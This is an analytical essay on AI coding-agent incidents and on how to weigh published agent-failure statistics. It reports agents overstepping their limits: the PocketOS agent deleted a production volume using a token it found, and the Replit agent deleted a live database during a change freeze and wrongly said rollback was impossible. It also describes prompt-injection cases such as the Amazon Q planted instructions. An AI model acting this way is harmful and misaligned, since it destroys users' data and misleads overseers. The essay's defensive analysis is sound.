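Press accounts of the recovery conflict, partly because there were two recoveries. PocketOS first restored its three-month-old backup. On Sunday, about two days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), published on 4 May, still reported significant gaps in the data and a recovery that took more than three days. Techzine also reported that PocketOS could not fully recover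 its recent data. Crane's later statement and Railway's account both contradict this, so later articles were probably repeating a claim of permanent loss from the first weekend.

Accounts also differ on how the agent got access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer gave the model access to production, while Crane and Railway describe a token that the agent found. A company that grants too much access should grant less, but if its agent can find keys, it should also move them out of the agent's reach.

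### Which change would have saved the database?

| Change | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Fewer tools | No deletion if the agent had lost its command line or its network access |
| Narrower credentials | No deletion if the token had allowed only domain changes |
| Enforced confirmation | No deletion if a person had seen the request and recognised the volume |
| Separate backups | The deletion still happens, but PocketOS can restore its recent data by itself |
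| Better decision by the model | No deletion, because the agent asks about the mismatch |

Removing Railway's own tools from the agent would not have prevented the deletion. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* points out that Railway's official MCP server leaves out destructive actions by design. The agent did not need that server because it could send the request from the command line. The deletion did not go through the MCP server, though Crane devotes much of his post to the server's dangers.

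A narrower token would have blocked this request, though perhaps not prevented the deletion. The agent had already responded to one credential problem by looking for another key. If Railway had refused the request, the agent might have stopped or searched the disk again. A narrow credential is therefore a reliable limit only if the agent cannot reach a broader one.

A confirmation step has a similar weakness. If the API had required only a second request repeating the volume's name, the agent could have sent it. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. Even then, a tired developer who sees only a request to delete volume 3d2c42fb may assume, as the agent apparently did, that the volume belongs to staging. The message would have to state that the volume holds live customer data.

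Railway instead added a delay to deletions made through its API. The API used to erase volumes immediately, but Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now waits 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. If the API had had this delay in April, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but someone could have undone the deletion as soon as the first customer complained.

PocketOS needed more than a second copy of its data. Railway's off-site copies eventually saved the data, but PocketOS did not know that Railway had a recent one, and the only copy it could restore by itself was three months old.

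Several of these changes would have prevented the deletion on their own. Crediting each change with everything it would have prevented therefore adds up to more than 100%, as with the two repairs in the invented refund example. It is fair to say that excessive permissions caused the deletion if this means that narrower permissions would probably have prevented it, but not if it means that nothing else would have.

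### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote "I violated every principle I was given", which Live Science used as a headline. Crane presents the reply as proof of which safety rules the agent ignored.

A model generates such a reply from its context, as it does any other text. Here the context would have included the project's rules, the agent's earlier calls and a question from the man whose database it had just deleted. It had no record of the computation that led to the deletion. Anything the model wrote before the call is better evidence of the cause than an explanation it wrote afterwards, although the earlier text may not reflect the cause either.

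The trace would make parts of the agent's reply easy to check, such as whether it had opened Railway's documentation before the call. But the agent also gave a reason for its action, that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and the trace can at most be consistent with that reason. The agent also overstated at least one violation, because the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The Verge sensibly advised readers to be skeptical of details that the chatbot reported about itself.

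Someone with the trace could give it and Crane's question to a model that had no part in the deletion. If that model wrote a similar first-person confession, there would be little reason to think the agent's confession contained special knowledge of the cause. To test the agent's explanation, the team could replay the run with a note that staging and production may share volumes. If the agent then left the volume alone, a mistaken belief about staging would be a plausible cause.

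### Replit, AWS and a television series

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. The agent also said he could not roll the database back, but he tried and it worked, so an agent's account of its own incident can be wrong even about simple facts. Lemkin's instruction had not removed the agent's permission to change live data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that the agent could break its working copy without affecting live records.

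The second case involves Kiro, a coding agent made by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage the previous December. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, anonymous Amazon employees told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* says the agent had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error.

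Amazon rejected the newspaper's conclusion. A spokesperson told CRN that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". In a post quoted by Slashdot, Amazon wrote that the outage affected Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions. It said that no customers had asked about the interruption, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The company nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

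Both explanations could be true, since Kiro may have made a bad decision to delete the environment and been able to carry it out because its access was misconfigured. Amazon's post does not show that an engineer with the same access would have made the same choice. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, a claim Amazon calls "entirely false".

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. According to The Insider, the broadcaster, TV4, changed its account during the day. TV4 first said it knew nothing about AI involvement, then denied that an agent had acted independently, and finally announced that an investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" and not AI.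 Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports TV4's finding that no AI was involved. Outsiders can't check TV4's account or Aftonbladet's, because TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. The case therefore doesn't belong in a count of confirmed agent incidents. The accounts agree that the backup failed and the raw footage survived. The editors have to cut the series again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

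| Incident | Trigger | Authority | Missing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Credential mismatch in staging | Account-wide token in an unrelated file | A limit on what the token could do, and a delay before deletion |
| Replit | Unclear, during a freeze on changes | Write access to the live database | Separate development and production databases |
| AWS | A problem in the environment, according to anonymous employees | Operator's role, wider than intended | Peer review of access to production |
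| Television edit | Disputed: a person or an agent | Access to the production server | A working backup |

At least the first three rows involve broad authority, but the missing barriers differ. A working backup would have saved the television series no matter who deleted it, while a narrower token would not have helped if an editor who was authorized to use the server deleted it by mistake.

### Cyera's 188 cases

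Four well-known incidents are a poor guide to the rest. Cyera, a data-security company, published a much larger collection in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). The paper started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from two incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. Claude Opus 4.7, given a series of prompts, cleaned the records, picked out the relevant cases and grouped them. Cyera's researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

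The article reports 344 verified cases that matter to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. It gives no measure of agreement between reviewers, so it is hard to know whether another team would have picked the same cases.

The categories raise further questions:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards and gained privileges | 59 |
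| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data and code | 65 |
| Disrupted services and physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption of data or results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |
| **Total** | **218** |

The total matches neither 188 nor 344. Counting some cases in two categories could explain a total above 188, but Halamish and Tokarev don't mention any overlap. The definition of the 188 cases also changes. In one passage they are cases without an attacker, and in another they are cases that directly involved production environments. A Cyera post on a developers' site describes them as the ones that "hit production". An agent can cause harm in production with or without an attacker, so the definitions are not interchangeable.

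Halamish and Tokarev sort their cases by impact, not by cause, so 59 of 218 (27%) is not the share of agent incidents caused by permissions. They use PocketOS as their example of deletion, although the agent used a token with far too much authority. Many of the other 64 deletions may also have depended on broad permissions. The 59 cases also include some in which the access was poorly controlled but caused no clear damage.

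Some of the cases also need checking. The article repeats that PocketOS permanently lost data, which Railway denies, and that AI tools caused at least two AWS disruptions, which Amazon denies. It lists three $47,000 bills as separate incidents, but the identical sums suggest that some could be retellings of the same event. In another case, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position and it moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two of his own accounts. The transfer was unauthorized, but it is very different from a company losing its database.

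Cyera sells products for the problem it describes, including data-loss prevention and Agent Guardian. To accompany Agent Guardian's launch, the company published a series in July about helpful agents causing harm. Most of the incidents can be traced to public reports, but Cyera's commercial interest is a reason to want to see the list of cases and the coding rules before relying on the totals.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

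Two other datasets come from organisations that do not sell agent security. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as incident 1469, based on three reports, and records that Railway helped recover the data. The OECD's incident monitor also has an entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Its summary, written by an AI system, mentions "significant data loss" but no recovery.

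These two databases are independent of Cyera, but Cyera used both as sources, and both rely heavily on press reports. If PocketOS appears in all three collections, it is still one incident, supported largely by one set of original accounts. Press reports can help researchers find cases, but establishing what happened requires checking the statements of the people involved.

None of these collections can show how often agents cause harm, because they don't record how many runs ended safely. They also miss incidents that companies keep private. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that companies probably underreport exposed data and poor access controls, partly because nobody notices the problem or the company quietly reverses the change.

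Growth in the counts is equally hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. If agents complete five times as many runs as the year before, and journalists become twice as likely to report a deletion, the number of reports rises tenfold with no change in the risk per run.

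The counts also cannot show how much broad permissions increase the risk. If nine out of ten deployed agents have broad credentials, nine out of ten reported incidents would involve such an agent even if permissions made no difference. To measure the effect, one would have to compare the number of harmful events per run between agents with broad credentials and agents with narrow ones that do similar work.

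A company can gather part of this evidence from its own systems. Once it enforces limits, it can log the blocked calls and have someone review a sample. If the shop's agent makes 40 forbidden refund requests in 10,000 runs, and 30 of them would have paid the wrong person, the limit prevents about three wrong refunds per 1,000 runs, unless the agent finds another way to pay.

### Planted instructions and excessive agency

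Nobody tried to make the agent cause harm in the incidents so far, but an attacker can exploit the same permissions by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The model receives its developer's instructions, a customer's message and a web page as text in one context, and it may follow a command that appears in any of them.

Suppose a customer adds a line to her complaint that reads like a notice from the shop's management and tells the agent to refund every order from the past month to her card. If the model follows it and its credentials cover all orders, the shop could lose a month's revenue. The same mistake would get her at most £40 for her kettle if the credentials covered only her own order and the payment service refunded only the original card.

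OWASP's "excessive agency" covers both attacks and accidents, because it applies whatever made the model's output bad. In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant that summarises a person's email can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards private messages to the attacker. Any one of three changes would prevent this. A tool that can only read mail would remove the excessive functionality, a credential that allows only reading would remove the excessive permissions, and requiring the user to press "send" would remove the excessive autonomy.

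Intelligibberish's *Your AI Agent Is the New Insider Threat* describes a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant. An attacker submitted a change to the product's code that contained instructions to delete files and cloud resources. The extension, which more than a million developers had installed, remained available in its altered form for five days. Amazon reported no functional damage. The case demonstrates only one route for planting instructions, because the attacker put them in the product itself rather than in an email or web page that the agent would later read. If the instructions had worked, the damage to each developer would have depended on which files and cloud accounts the assistant could reach.

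Permissions cannot stop every attack of this kind. An agent that must read private data and send messages to do its job can still send the data to the wrong person, even when the agent's credentials are appropriate.

### The model erred and the system allowed it

People involved in these incidents tend to blame whatever they don't control. Cooper described PocketOS as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, although he acknowledged that the old API route lacked a delay. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of the model's responsibility. Amazon blamed a user's access settings rather than its AI product.

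There is a good argument that the model erred. Scripts and engineers had used Railway's API with the same access, which became dangerous only with the decision to delete the volume. Abdelwahab argues that a person generally knows the difference between staging and production even when an API treats them alike. A careful engineer with the same token would probably have asked about the credential mismatch.

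One can argue equally well that the system allowed the deletion, since a buggy script, a thief with the token or an exhausted engineer could have sent the same request. PocketOS could not retrain Claude, but it could have kept the token off that machine, and Railway could have delayed the deletion, without either company having to predict what a model would do.

Both arguments can be correct because the harm needs several things to happen together. As a rough model:

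expected losses per year = runs per year × P(harmful call) × P(credentials allow it) × P(nobody can undo it)

Suppose a company's agent does 20,000 runs a year and attempts a destructive call against production in one run out of 10,000. If its credentials allow all such calls and half of them can't be undone, the company averages one permanent loss a year. A better model that attempts half as many of these calls would reduce this to one loss every two years. Credentials that block 90% of the calls would reduce it to one every ten years, and both changes together would reduce it to one every 20 years.

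The arithmetic assumes that each probability stays the same when another changes. That may be false if an agent responds to a blocked call by looking for a key that permits it, or if developers who trust a new model give it more access.

Permissions also matter less when the harmful action is part of the job. If the refund agent pays £20 too little to a customer who is owed a refund, no sensible limit on its permissions would have blocked the payment. Only a better decision or a check of the amount would have helped. Few agents need permission to delete a production database, so database deletions make the case for narrower permissions look stronger than it is for many everyday failures.

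### Enforced limits and their costs

The PocketOS agent took a destructive action even though, Crane says, both Cursor's instructions and his project's own told it not to. Written instructions make a bad call less likely, but a credential that doesn't permit deletion makes a delete call fail. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, broken constraints were the most common reason developers objected, so instructions alone are a weak defence against a rare but ruinous call.

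Instructions are still useful because they take almost no effort to add and can express rules that permissions can't, such as "ask the customer which order she means if she mentions two". They can also mean fewer blocked calls for someone to investigate. A shop should use permissions to enforce the rules it can't risk an agent breaking, and put the rest in instructions.

Each enforced limit makes the agent less useful in some way. A refund credential that covers one customer at a time prevents the agent from combining two accounts from the same household. A coding agent without network access cannot download a library it needs. Narrow tokens also take work to create, replace and keep separate, which is one reason developers choose a broad token that works everywhere.

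Reading confirmations takes attention. Suppose an agent asks a developer for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is dangerous. She sees a dangerous one about every 50 days. By then she may be approving requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. If she reads one in ten, she catches about one dangerous request in ten. Asking only before deletions and payments might reduce the requests to two a day, few enough for her to read them all.

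Cursor's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* describes a way to reduce the interruptions. The agent runs commands freely inside a restricted environment and asks for approval mainly before using the internet. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume went over the internet, so a sandbox with that setting should have made the agent ask first. Crane's post does not mention whether the agent was running in one.

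A setting may also enforce less than its name suggests. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complained that under the default sandbox setting, the list of allowed commands did not restrict what the agent could run in his workspace, which was his computer's entire disk. This is one user's account, but a team can check its own settings by asking the agent, on a copy of the system, to run a harmless command that the limit should block.

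Delays and backups cause fewer interruptions. A 48-hour delay on deletions requires no approval, though it uses some storage and makes anyone who needs the data gone wait. It works because somebody can reverse a deletion, but a delay can't help with an email that has already reached the wrong person. The shop could hold large refunds for an hour before sending them. Backups need credentials that the agent cannot reach, and somebody has to practise restoring them. Mastiff's backup failed when it was needed, and in the personal assistant that Wu studied, a backup had been failing for 60 days before anyone noticed.

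Before adopting a limit, the shop can measure how many requests the agent would no longer be able to complete. If it replays 200 successful runs with narrower credentials and six no longer finish, a clerk will have to handle about 3% of the requests that the agent used to complete.

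## Checking a published failure statistic

Someone deciding whether to build an agent has no failures of their own to count or replay, and usually starts from a published percentage. The best-known claims are that 95% of AI pilots fail, that 88% of AI agents never reach production, and that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. All three go back to a real source, but only the last was originally about agents, and it is a forecast.

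### Five steps

Suppose the shop's finance director reads that "40% of customer-service agents fail." She can check the claim in five steps.

1. Find the first source, meaning the people who counted something, asked somebody or made a prediction. A page that names an organization but no document leaves nothing to look up. Links can also lead in a circle. IDC's *Time for the AI Pivot*, a white paper from a market-research firm, reports IDC's own finding about AI pilots and credits it to the news site cio.com.
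2. Write the figure as a fraction. This requires knowing what one unit is (a project, a run, a call or an event), which units count as failures, which belong in the denominator, and what period they cover. If the 40% is a share of projects, it gives no information about how many customers get the wrong refund.
3. Ask who assigned the cause, and how. A reviewer may have read traces, a manager may have ticked a box, or an analyst may have offered an opinion after seeing the results.
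4. Decide whether the figure is a measurement, a survey answer or a forecast. The payment service's record of refunds is a measurement. A manager's guess at how many refunds went wrong is a survey answer, even if 3,000 managers make the same guess.
5. Put the source's own sentence next to the quotation and compare them word by word. "Proofs of concept" may have become "agents", and "have not reached" may have become "never reach".

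It also helps to compare the numbers on a page with one another. Torres (2026) reports in *We Deployed AI Agents to Production* that AI tools bought from specialist vendors succeed about 67% of the time and tools built in-house 33% of the time, so bought tools succeed twice as often. But elsewhere on the page, Torres writes that in-house tools succeed "only one-third as often". Somebody probably turned "a third of the time" into "a third as often". Beam AI repeats the mistake in *Why AI Agents Fail in Production*, where it reports that bought tools succeed roughly three times as often.

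### "95% of pilots fail"

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI), a group that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops protocols for agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They studied generative AI in general, which includes chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents.

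*MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), an article in the business magazine Fortune, incorrectly gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Torres gives the same wrong numbers, so he probably relied on press coverage and not on the report.

The definition of success also differs between versions of the statistic. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who read the report several times looking for support for the 95%. The closest he found was a 5% figure for custom company tools that were "successfully implemented", which meant they had "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". Werbach points out that a tool can fail that test and still bring some return. Estrada's article describes the 5% as pilots that achieve rapid revenue acceleration, which is an even odder test because a refund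 agent could work perfectly for years without accelerating revenue.

The report also tracks companies from evaluation to production. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) quotes the shares in the second column of this table, and dividing those shares gives the third column.

| Stage, for custom or company-grade tools | Share of all organizations | Share of the previous stage |
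|---|---|---|
| Evaluated a tool | 60% | |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 33% |
| Reached production | 5% | 25% |

A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore reached production. Of all organizations, 40% never evaluated such a tool, and another 40% evaluated one but ran no pilot. The 95% that did not reach production includes both groups, so it is not the failure rate of pilots. The report gives higher figures for general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Over 80% of organizations had explored or piloted them, and nearly 40% had deployed them, which is about half of those that tried.

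Raynovich objects that the report's chart leaves unclear whether the 5% is a share of all organizations or only of those that ran a pilot. In the second case, the 95% headline would be right about organizations that ran a pilot, and only 1% of all organizations would have reached production. The sentence that Virtualization Review quotes fits the first reading better, because it starts with 60% of organizations and continues with 20% and 5%. If the 5% includes only organizations whose tools had the required impact, others may have reached production without it, and more than a quarter of those that ran a pilot would have reached production.

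A quarter is still a rough figure. Large companies in the study took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation, so a recent pilot counts as a failure even if it hasn't had time to finish. Suppose 20 companies have started pilots, ten of them last month, and five of the other ten have reached production. The success rate is 25% for all 20 but 50% for the ten that have had enough time. The sample may also be small. If the 5% was calculated from the 52 organizations, it represents two or three of them, and three out of 52 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16%.

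The 67% and 33% success rates also conflict with the 95% failure rate. Any mixture of bought and in-house tools should succeed between 33% and 67% of the time, far above 5%. The report must be using a different denominator or a different test of success, and a writer who quotes these figures alongside the 95% needs to explain which.

Raynovich's criticism of the report's missing data is much stronger than his own evidence against the 95% figure, which is not much better than the report's. His company, Futuriom, has collected more than 130 published cases of businesses reporting gains from AI, and he argues that a 95% failure rate is impossible when some of the world's largest companies are succeeding. But if 2,600 companies had tried AI and 95% had failed, 130 would still have succeeded. He also acknowledges that his collection favors successes.

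He also suspects that the report is marketing for NANDA's own technology. The report's explanation for the failures is that most systems do not retain feedback or adapt to their users, and NANDA develops infrastructure for agents. This is a reason to check how the researchers reached that explanation, though not evidence that it is wrong. Fortune (2025) later noted that investors had read the study as evidence against AI as a whole and sold their shares, although that was not quite what the researchers had said.

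### Gartner's forecast

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The only survey data in the press release (Gartner, 2025) come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% had not invested, and the other 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll results don't cover cancellations, so the 40% figure rests on the judgment of Gartner's analysts. A fuller report is available to Gartner's clients.

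The release does not define the denominator either, and this could decide whether the forecast comes true. Suppose 1,000 projects existed in June 2025, another 4,000 start before the end of 2027, and companies cancel 450 of the old projects and 800 of the new ones. The cancellation rate is then 45% for the projects that existed when Gartner made its prediction and 25% for all 5,000.

Articles from 2026 still repeat the original figure. Beam AI cites it alongside a mid-2026 assessment by Forrester, another research firm, but that assessment describes what holds agents back and doesn't count cancelled projects. Nobody can test the forecast fully before 2028. Until then, it is evidence of what Gartner expected in 2025, but not of how many projects have failed.

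Torres first presents the forecast as a forecast. Later, he writes without a source that 40% of agentic projects "fail specifically due to hidden costs". If that figure also comes from Gartner, he has restated a prediction as a fact and left out two of its three reasons.

Gartner blames weak models at least in part for the 40%, but Beam AI argues that they are not the cause, because the reasons Gartner lists are costs, value and risk controls. In the same Gartner press release, analyst Anushree Verma says that most agentic products lack significant value because current models "don't have the maturity and agency" to achieve complex goals on their own. Cancelling some of the projects may also be a good decision, since Verma says that many of them did not need an agent.

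The release also contains optimistic forecasts. Gartner expects a third of business software applications to include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. That forecast has the same kind of support as the 40% figure, though it is of little use in articles about why agents fail.

### "88% never reach production"

The 88% figure originally described proofs of concept, which are small trials to find out whether an idea can work. Lenovo and IDC published the *CIO Playbook 2025* (2025) in regional editions, each with its own numbers. SoftwareSeni's *Why 88 to 95 Percent of Enterprise AI Pilots Never Reach Production* and Forte Group's *From 33 prototypes to 4 production models* give the global version.

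| Version | Proofs of concept or pilots | In production | Not in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and the Middle East | 41 | 5 | 88% |
| Asia/Pacific | 23 | 3 | 87% |
| Global | 33 | 4 | 88% |
| IDC white paper | about 37 | about 5 | about 86% |

The differences between the percentages mean little, because rounding the numbers of launches could easily account for them.

Forte Group credits the 33 and the 4 to a survey of nearly 3,000 people. The regional editions draw on large surveys that Lenovo commissioned, with 620 respondents in Europe and the Middle East and 900 in Asia/Pacific. But both editions credit the counts of proofs of concept to a different IDC survey from 2024, Future Enterprise Resiliency and Spending, and give no sample size next to them, so the large samples may not apply to the 88%.

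The counts cover all kinds of AI, including systems that forecast demand or recognise images. In Lenovo's own surveys, generative AI made up 11% of companies' AI work over the past year in both regions, and agents can only have been part of that 11%.

The numbers in IDC's white paper are averages per company, and dividing one average by another can misrepresent the typical company. Suppose one company runs 100 proofs of concept and launches two, while four others each run five and launch three. The five companies average 24 proofs of concept and 2.8 launches, so 88% of proofs of concept have not reached production, even though four of the five companies launched most of theirs.

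Counting the 88% as failures is also doubtful. A company runs a proof of concept to learn whether an idea is worth building, so finding out at low cost that it isn't is a good result. In ITdaily's *From test to production and a love of hybrid*, a research director at IDC Europe recalls that barely 10% had reached production and calls this "not bad for non-committal tests" at such an early stage. Lenovo's Asia/Pacific edition reports that 94% of companies using AI found that it met or exceeded their expectations. But under a stricter test in the same edition, 62% of production launches were successful. Multiplying that by 3/23 gives 8% of all proofs of concept, which agrees with the edition's statement that fewer than 10% succeeded.

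"Never" is wrong too, because a survey at one date cannot show what happens to a trial later. A year later, Lenovo published a new IDC survey of 3,120 people, conducted in September and October 2025, in which 46% of proofs of concept had progressed to production. That would leave 54% outside production, compared with 88% in the earlier survey. A rise from 12% to 46% in a year is hard to believe without comparing the two surveys' questions and the kinds of company they covered. Either way, anyone who cites 88% as the current rate is ignoring a newer figure from the same two companies.

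The wording changed quickly. By April 2025, Mhashilkar's *88% of AI projects never leave the lab* (2025) used "AI projects" in its headline, although the article text referred to proofs of concept. In March 2026, TechTarget's *Why 88% of AI pilots never reach production* (2026) used "AI pilots", and Digital Applied's *Why 88% of AI Agents Fail Production* (2026) applied the number to agents.

Digital Applied says the 88% comes from its own analysis of agent projects in 2024 and 2025, so the match with Lenovo's figure could be a coincidence. It says it analyzed "hundreds" of initiatives but gives no sampling method alongside the result. Torres cites cio.com and Digital Applied together for a single 88%, which makes them look like two confirmations of the same finding. A more careful claim would be that companies in a 2024 IDC survey had put about 12% of their proofs of concept for AI of all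 kinds into production.

Articles also explain the number in different ways. SoftwareSeni quotes IDC's Ashish Nadkarni, who infers from the low conversion rate that companies' data, processes and computer systems are not ready. In Forte Group's article, Nadkarni blames panic among company boards and a lack of funding for trials. TechTarget lists unclear goals, gaps in data and a lack of expertise. A count of 33 trials and four launches does not show why so few trials led to launches, though these explanations may all be right.

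### Percentages for causes

Figures for why projects fail are usually weaker than figures for how many fail, because somebody has to decide the cause of each failure. Digital Applied attributes 34% of agent project failures to scope creep, the gradual addition of tasks to a project, and 27% to poor data. It attributes 14% to security reviews, 9% to difficult integration, 7% to cost, 5% to weak governance and 4% to resistance within the organization.

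These seven shares add up to 100%, but the same page says the seven patterns account for 94% of failures. If they are shares of that 94%, scope creep and poor data together cause 57% of all failures, not the 61% that Digital Applied claims. The governance category also includes agents that were shut down after an incident in production, so they cannot be among the 88% that supposedly never reached production. Without a list of cases, a reader cannot tell whether these are writing errors or signs that nobody counted the failures.

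The Agent Brief's *Six failure modes in tool-using agents, and the patterns that fix them* claims that two failure modes account for 63% of incidents in 4,000 anonymized production traces. One is schema drift, where a tool's definition changes between releases without anyone noticing. The other is silent partial failure, where a tool reports success but returns degraded data, as `find_order` did when it left out three of the six mugs. The item is labeled "DeepMind", the name of Google's AI laboratory, but names no paper or researchers.

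A study of that size would be better evidence about production than almost anything else available, so the missing reference is a serious problem. A reader would need to know whose agents were studied, who labelled the traces, and how many incidents the traces contained. The 63% is a share of incidents, though people also repeat it as a share of the 4,000 traces. If 200 traces contained an incident, the two modes would appear in 126, or about 3% of all traces. Neither mode involves a model choosing the wrong tool. Schema drift could make a wrong choice more likely by changing a tool's description, but the summary gives no figure for that.

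Another claim, that tool misuse causes 31% of production failures, circulates without a study that readers can look up. In the early version of MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, misalignment between agents and poor verification each account for 31.4% of failures. Neither category is tool misuse, and the similar figure may be a coincidence. Even with a source, the claim would need a definition of "tool misuse".

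The claim that 73% of deployments suffer reliability failures has no traceable source either. The nearest match is in Torres's article, which credits OWASP with finding prompt injection (planted instructions) in over 73% of the production AI deployments that auditors examined. Torres does not name the OWASP document or say whether auditors found attacks or only exploitable weaknesses. If the two claims share an origin, somebody misreported a security finding as a reliability finding. Companies that commission security audits may also differ from those that don't, so the figure may not apply to deployments in general.

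Torres also attributes 65% of business AI failures in 2025 to context drift or memory loss during long tasks, without naming who counted them. This figure can't be meaningfully added to or ranked against The Agent Brief's 63%, Digital Applied's 61% and the 31% for tool misuse, because the shares refer to different things, including cancelled projects and incidents in running agents. The four figures total 220%, but shares of causes can add up to more than 100% when failures have several causes, as in the invented refund experiment.

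Beam AI claims that three gaps account for "most" of what people call model failure: unclear criteria for success, lack of access to tools or data, and outdated tests. The article gives no percentage or count to support this. Beam sells a platform for agents and says it described the three causes this way because its product addresses each of them. The causes are plausible, and each could be worth checking in a failing agent. But the company chose them to fit its product, so the list is poor evidence of which causes are most common.

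### MAST as a production finding

MAST has a public paper, data and measures of agreement, so claims based on it are easy to check, but people still repeat its percentages as findings about production. For example, the claim "Almost a quarter of production agent failures are caused by poor verification" uses a number close to the 23.5% in the NeurIPS version, but presents labels as causes and benchmark runs as production work. It would be accurate to say that 23.5% of the failure labels in MAST's benchmark runs concerned verification, which gives no reason to expect the same share at the shop.

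The exact percentage can help identify which version a writer used. Verification's share is 31.4% in the earliest version and 21.3% in the intermediate one, so two articles with different numbers may be quoting different versions of the same project's results. Articles that agree to the decimal are probably not independent.

### No figure for unconstrained tool selection

No published study appears to measure what share of production failures unconstrained tool selection causes. Claims that it is a main cause, or that it causes a particular percentage of failures, are not based on measurements, though the share could still be large.

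Several existing figures could be mistaken for the one being checked. Li and colleagues found that tool misuse accounted for 14.9% of the episodes reported on GitHub, but that category includes wrong arguments. The experiments with long tool lists isolated failures to use the right tool, but they used benchmarks and mostly older models. Digital Applied's page, one of those that give shares without a source, lists seven patterns but has no category for tool choice.

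A study that could supply the number would have to meet these conditions:

- It covers agents in production at several companies, with a random sample of runs from each.
- Reviewers determine failure from the state of the company's systems, not from the agent's report.
- The trace records which tools the model could pick at every step, and whether a program or person checked the pick.
- At least two people independently decide whether the agent should have used another tool, and the study reports how far they agreed.
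- The researchers replay both failed and successful runs with a narrower tool set or a check on the pick.

The number of runs may be the main obstacle. If the true share is around 10% of failures, researchers would need about 384 failed runs to estimate it to within 3 percentage points (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03²). If an agent fails in 2% of its runs, reviewers would have to examine about 19,000 randomly chosen runs to find that many failures, and the result would apply only to that agent.

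With an experiment on live requests, the shop would not have to decide the cause of each failure. It could randomly assign half of its customers to an agent with the full tool set and the other half to an agent with a narrower one, then compare the failure rates. If narrowing the tools prevented a tenth of the failures, the rate would fall from 2% to 1.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the shop would need about 73,000 runs in each group. A large company could do this if its software can compare every refund with the order and the policy, but a shop with 1,000 requests a month would need about 12 years.

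This experiment would measure the net effect of narrowing the tool set, including the worse results some customers would get when a tool they needed was missing. That number is more useful for the shop's decision than the share of failures in which the agent picked the wrong tool, which the experiment would not measure.

### What a weak figure is good for

A badly sourced number can still draw attention to a real problem. NANDA's researchers and IDC surveyed different people with different questions, and both found that most AI trials had not reached production. Forte Group also cites S&P Global, which found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. None of these figures is a failure rate for agents, but together they give the shop reason to expect that a trial may fail and to limit what it spends before finding out.

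The same goes for causes. The Agent Brief advises developers to test every external tool automatically for changes in its definition, and to check that results are complete and recent instead of trusting a success code. Those checks would have caught the rival shop's old returns policy. The advice takes little effort to follow, and it would be good even if the 63% were invented, because the fault experiments by Kaynar and colleagues show that agents turn incomplete results into false answers.

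Such a figure can't help the shop choose between repairs. Suppose the shop can either add better checks on its tools or rewrite its unclear returns policy, but not both. An engineer who believes the 63% will choose the checks. If a review of 50 failed runs finds that five involved bad tool results and 30 involved the policy, the checks could prevent at most five of the 50 failures. Reading those 50 traces might take a few days, and the shop would learn more from them than from any of the percentages above.

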